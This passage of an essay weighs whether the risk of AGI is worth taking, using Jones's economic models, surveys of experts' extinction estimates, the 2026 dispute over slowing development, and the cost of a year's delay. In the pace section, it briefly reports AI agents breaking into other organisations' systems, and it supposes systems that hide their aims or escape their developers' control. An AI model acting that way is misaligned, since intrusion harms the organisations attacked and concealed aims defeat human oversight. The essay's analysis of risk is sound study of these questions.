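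This is the strongest economic argument for taking a substantial risk, but it assumes that AGI is the only way to get those extra years. Medicine has lengthened lives for over a century without it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that tools without this combination could still transform medicine and science. If such tools delivered half of the medical benefit, only the other half would count as a reason to take the risk of building AGI.

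### What the model leaves out

Jones's baseline gives the same answers as counting only people alive today. If he gives later years more weight, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

The 91% figure depends heavily on leaving out the option of waiting, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Someone who cared about the next thousand years would lose very little by getting the same medicine fifty years later at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, extends his model by adding a choice of how long to pause. A 2025 correction to its code showed that pausing was best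 in some cases that the original calculation had missed.

The model also has one planner deciding for everybody, although people would reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. With *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. Poor people have more to gain from growth, but if wages collapse and the gains go to the owners of capital, people who live on wages would bear the same risk of extinction as shareholders without receiving any of the benefit.

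Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces the same risk of dying in both cases. But in the second case survivors can rebuild, and many people would consider that a very large difference.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People who disagree about whether to build AGI might still agree to spend money on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

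In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This ignores future generations. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

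The weak point is the effectiveness of the spending, which Jones had to assume. If the spending were one-fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero. He therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also hard to see how 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,000 a person, could go into alignment research every year without much of it being wasted or paying for more capable AI.

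The case for spending well above zero is stronger than the case for any of these percentages. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think arguments based on the interests of future generations go too far for a democracy to act on, because they would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

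### What experts say about the outcome

All these calculations need a probability of extinction, which usually comes from a survey. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

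The median may have risen since. Hanania reports a median of 10% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, citing a survey from December 2024 that is apparently the latest by AI Impacts. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more.

Many AI researchers think both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are possible. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. In a smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad.

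The answers depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard talk nearly the same question, and the median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. People who fear AI are presumably more likely to attend a talk about its existential risk. A milder version of this problem could affect the 2023 AI Impacts survey, since only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

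The wording of a question also affects the answers. When AI Impacts asked about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the figure for extinction from AI in general. The general question includes the specific one, so the same people could not give both answers consistently. Different researchers answered each version, which might explain the gap, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that misunderstandings have made the survey seem less robust than it is.

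Forecasters with a good record give much lower numbers. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, so their record may not carry over to an unprecedented event eighty years away. They may also underestimate AI progress, as the institute's experts tend to.

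A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to one result from the institute's newer panel. The experts had predicted, on average, that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that rapid AI progress had happened, which is different from giving such progress a 23% chance. Someone who thought rapid progress impossible could still give that answer if he expected 23% of his colleagues to be wrong.

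A low threshold for catastrophe raises the estimated probability of one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, counted as catastrophic.

### Why these numbers are opinions

An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AGI expresses how worried someone is as a number that can be used in calculations. Nobody can check it the way they can check a forecast of a 10% chance of rain, by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of such days, because there is no series of worlds that have built AGI.

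*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. The models learned from text in which people discuss these same estimates, so their agreement with the researchers' recent median is not independent confirmation.

Some critics think the claims about catastrophe are too vague to assess. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. In the same article, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily make a lethal virus, because every step has to happen in the right order under the right conditions.

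Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why detailed evidence of extinction risk is hard to provide. If a person can describe a route to extinction, finding that route doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, and researchers are reluctant to publish instructions for one. This explanation is fair, but the evidence would also be missing if there were no danger.

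Treating an uncertain probability as zero would still be a mistake. A 5% risk is almost exactly at Jones's limit for 10% growth with *γ* = 2, while the 2023 mean of 16.2% is far above it. Both are well below his limit if AI halves the death rate. The surveys therefore aren't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking, even for someone who accepts everything else in the model.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

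After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, several people inside the industry called for slower development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they could not control. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

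Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also argued for slowing down. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told staff that he was open to a slower pace.

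Supporters of a slowdown argue that a race doesn't allow enough time for safety work. Researchers need to find out why agents misbehave, and governments need to set up inspections and prepare for job losses. The faster progress that METR reported at Anthropic in November makes this more urgent. Aguirre goes further and wants governments to cap the compute used to train and run AI, and to hold developers of highly autonomous general systems strictly liable for harm. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

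The US president, Donald Trump, rejected a slowdown. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". It also reports that, after meeting technology leaders at the White House, he said they had signed a "constitution", which is a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

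Rivalry between countries is a serious objection to one country pausing alone, especially if the main danger is that a hostile government gets AGI first. It is a poor objection if the main danger is misalignment, because no country would gain from being the first to build a system it couldn't control. It also doesn't count against an agreement that binds both sides, although each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

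Other opponents doubt that the danger is close. In Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says "we are very far away" and that he would worry much more about an escaped virus. A call to slow down can also benefit the company that makes it, if competitors slow down more. But OpenAI gave something up when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so commercial advantage can't explain everything.

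Most Americans would prefer AI to develop more slowly. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the wording differed in each. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers one of the October polls, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In another October poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. These answers make it hard to claim that the public has agreed to take the risk, though they don't show how much income or medical progress people would give up for safety. Researchers are more divided, with almost 40% of the 103 in the October survey wanting the most advanced systems to develop more slowly.

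### What a year's delay would cost

About 62 million people die each year. If AGI would halve the world's death rate, about 31 million more people would die if it were delayed by a year, or 0.37% of the world's 8.3 billion. This holds even if the death rate would fall gradually, because the delay would also push back all later progress by a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so lowering its probability by 0.37 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average.

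Whether delaying AGI by a year would prevent at least as many deaths as it causes depends on the initial risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 20%, removing less than a fiftieth of it would be enough. If it is 1%, the delay would have to remove more than a third of it. If it is 0.3%, no delay could prevent as many deaths as it causes.

Jones's fuller model also counts the income lost by waiting. With *γ* = 2 and AI that brings 10% growth, halves the death rate and carries a 5% risk if used now, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 4.4%. Most of that reduction is needed to offset the deaths that AI would have prevented during the year, and Jones assumes a death rate somewhat higher than the world's today. Even if waiting removed the risk entirely, it would be worth waiting only a little over eight years.

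That limit applies to people alive now, and even they would disagree about it. An 85-year-old might lose her only chance of a longer life, while a 20-year-old could wait a decade and still get most of the benefit. Future generations would lose almost nothing from a delay. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years and every year counts equally, a one-year delay loses at most 0.1% of the total, so reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would justify it.

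These figures assume that everyone waits and uses the time well. An extra year would probably help with misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, but it might do little about a system that hides its aims. If only the leading company paused for a year, with a rival three months behind, AGI would be delayed by just three months, and the rival would decide how carefully to build it.
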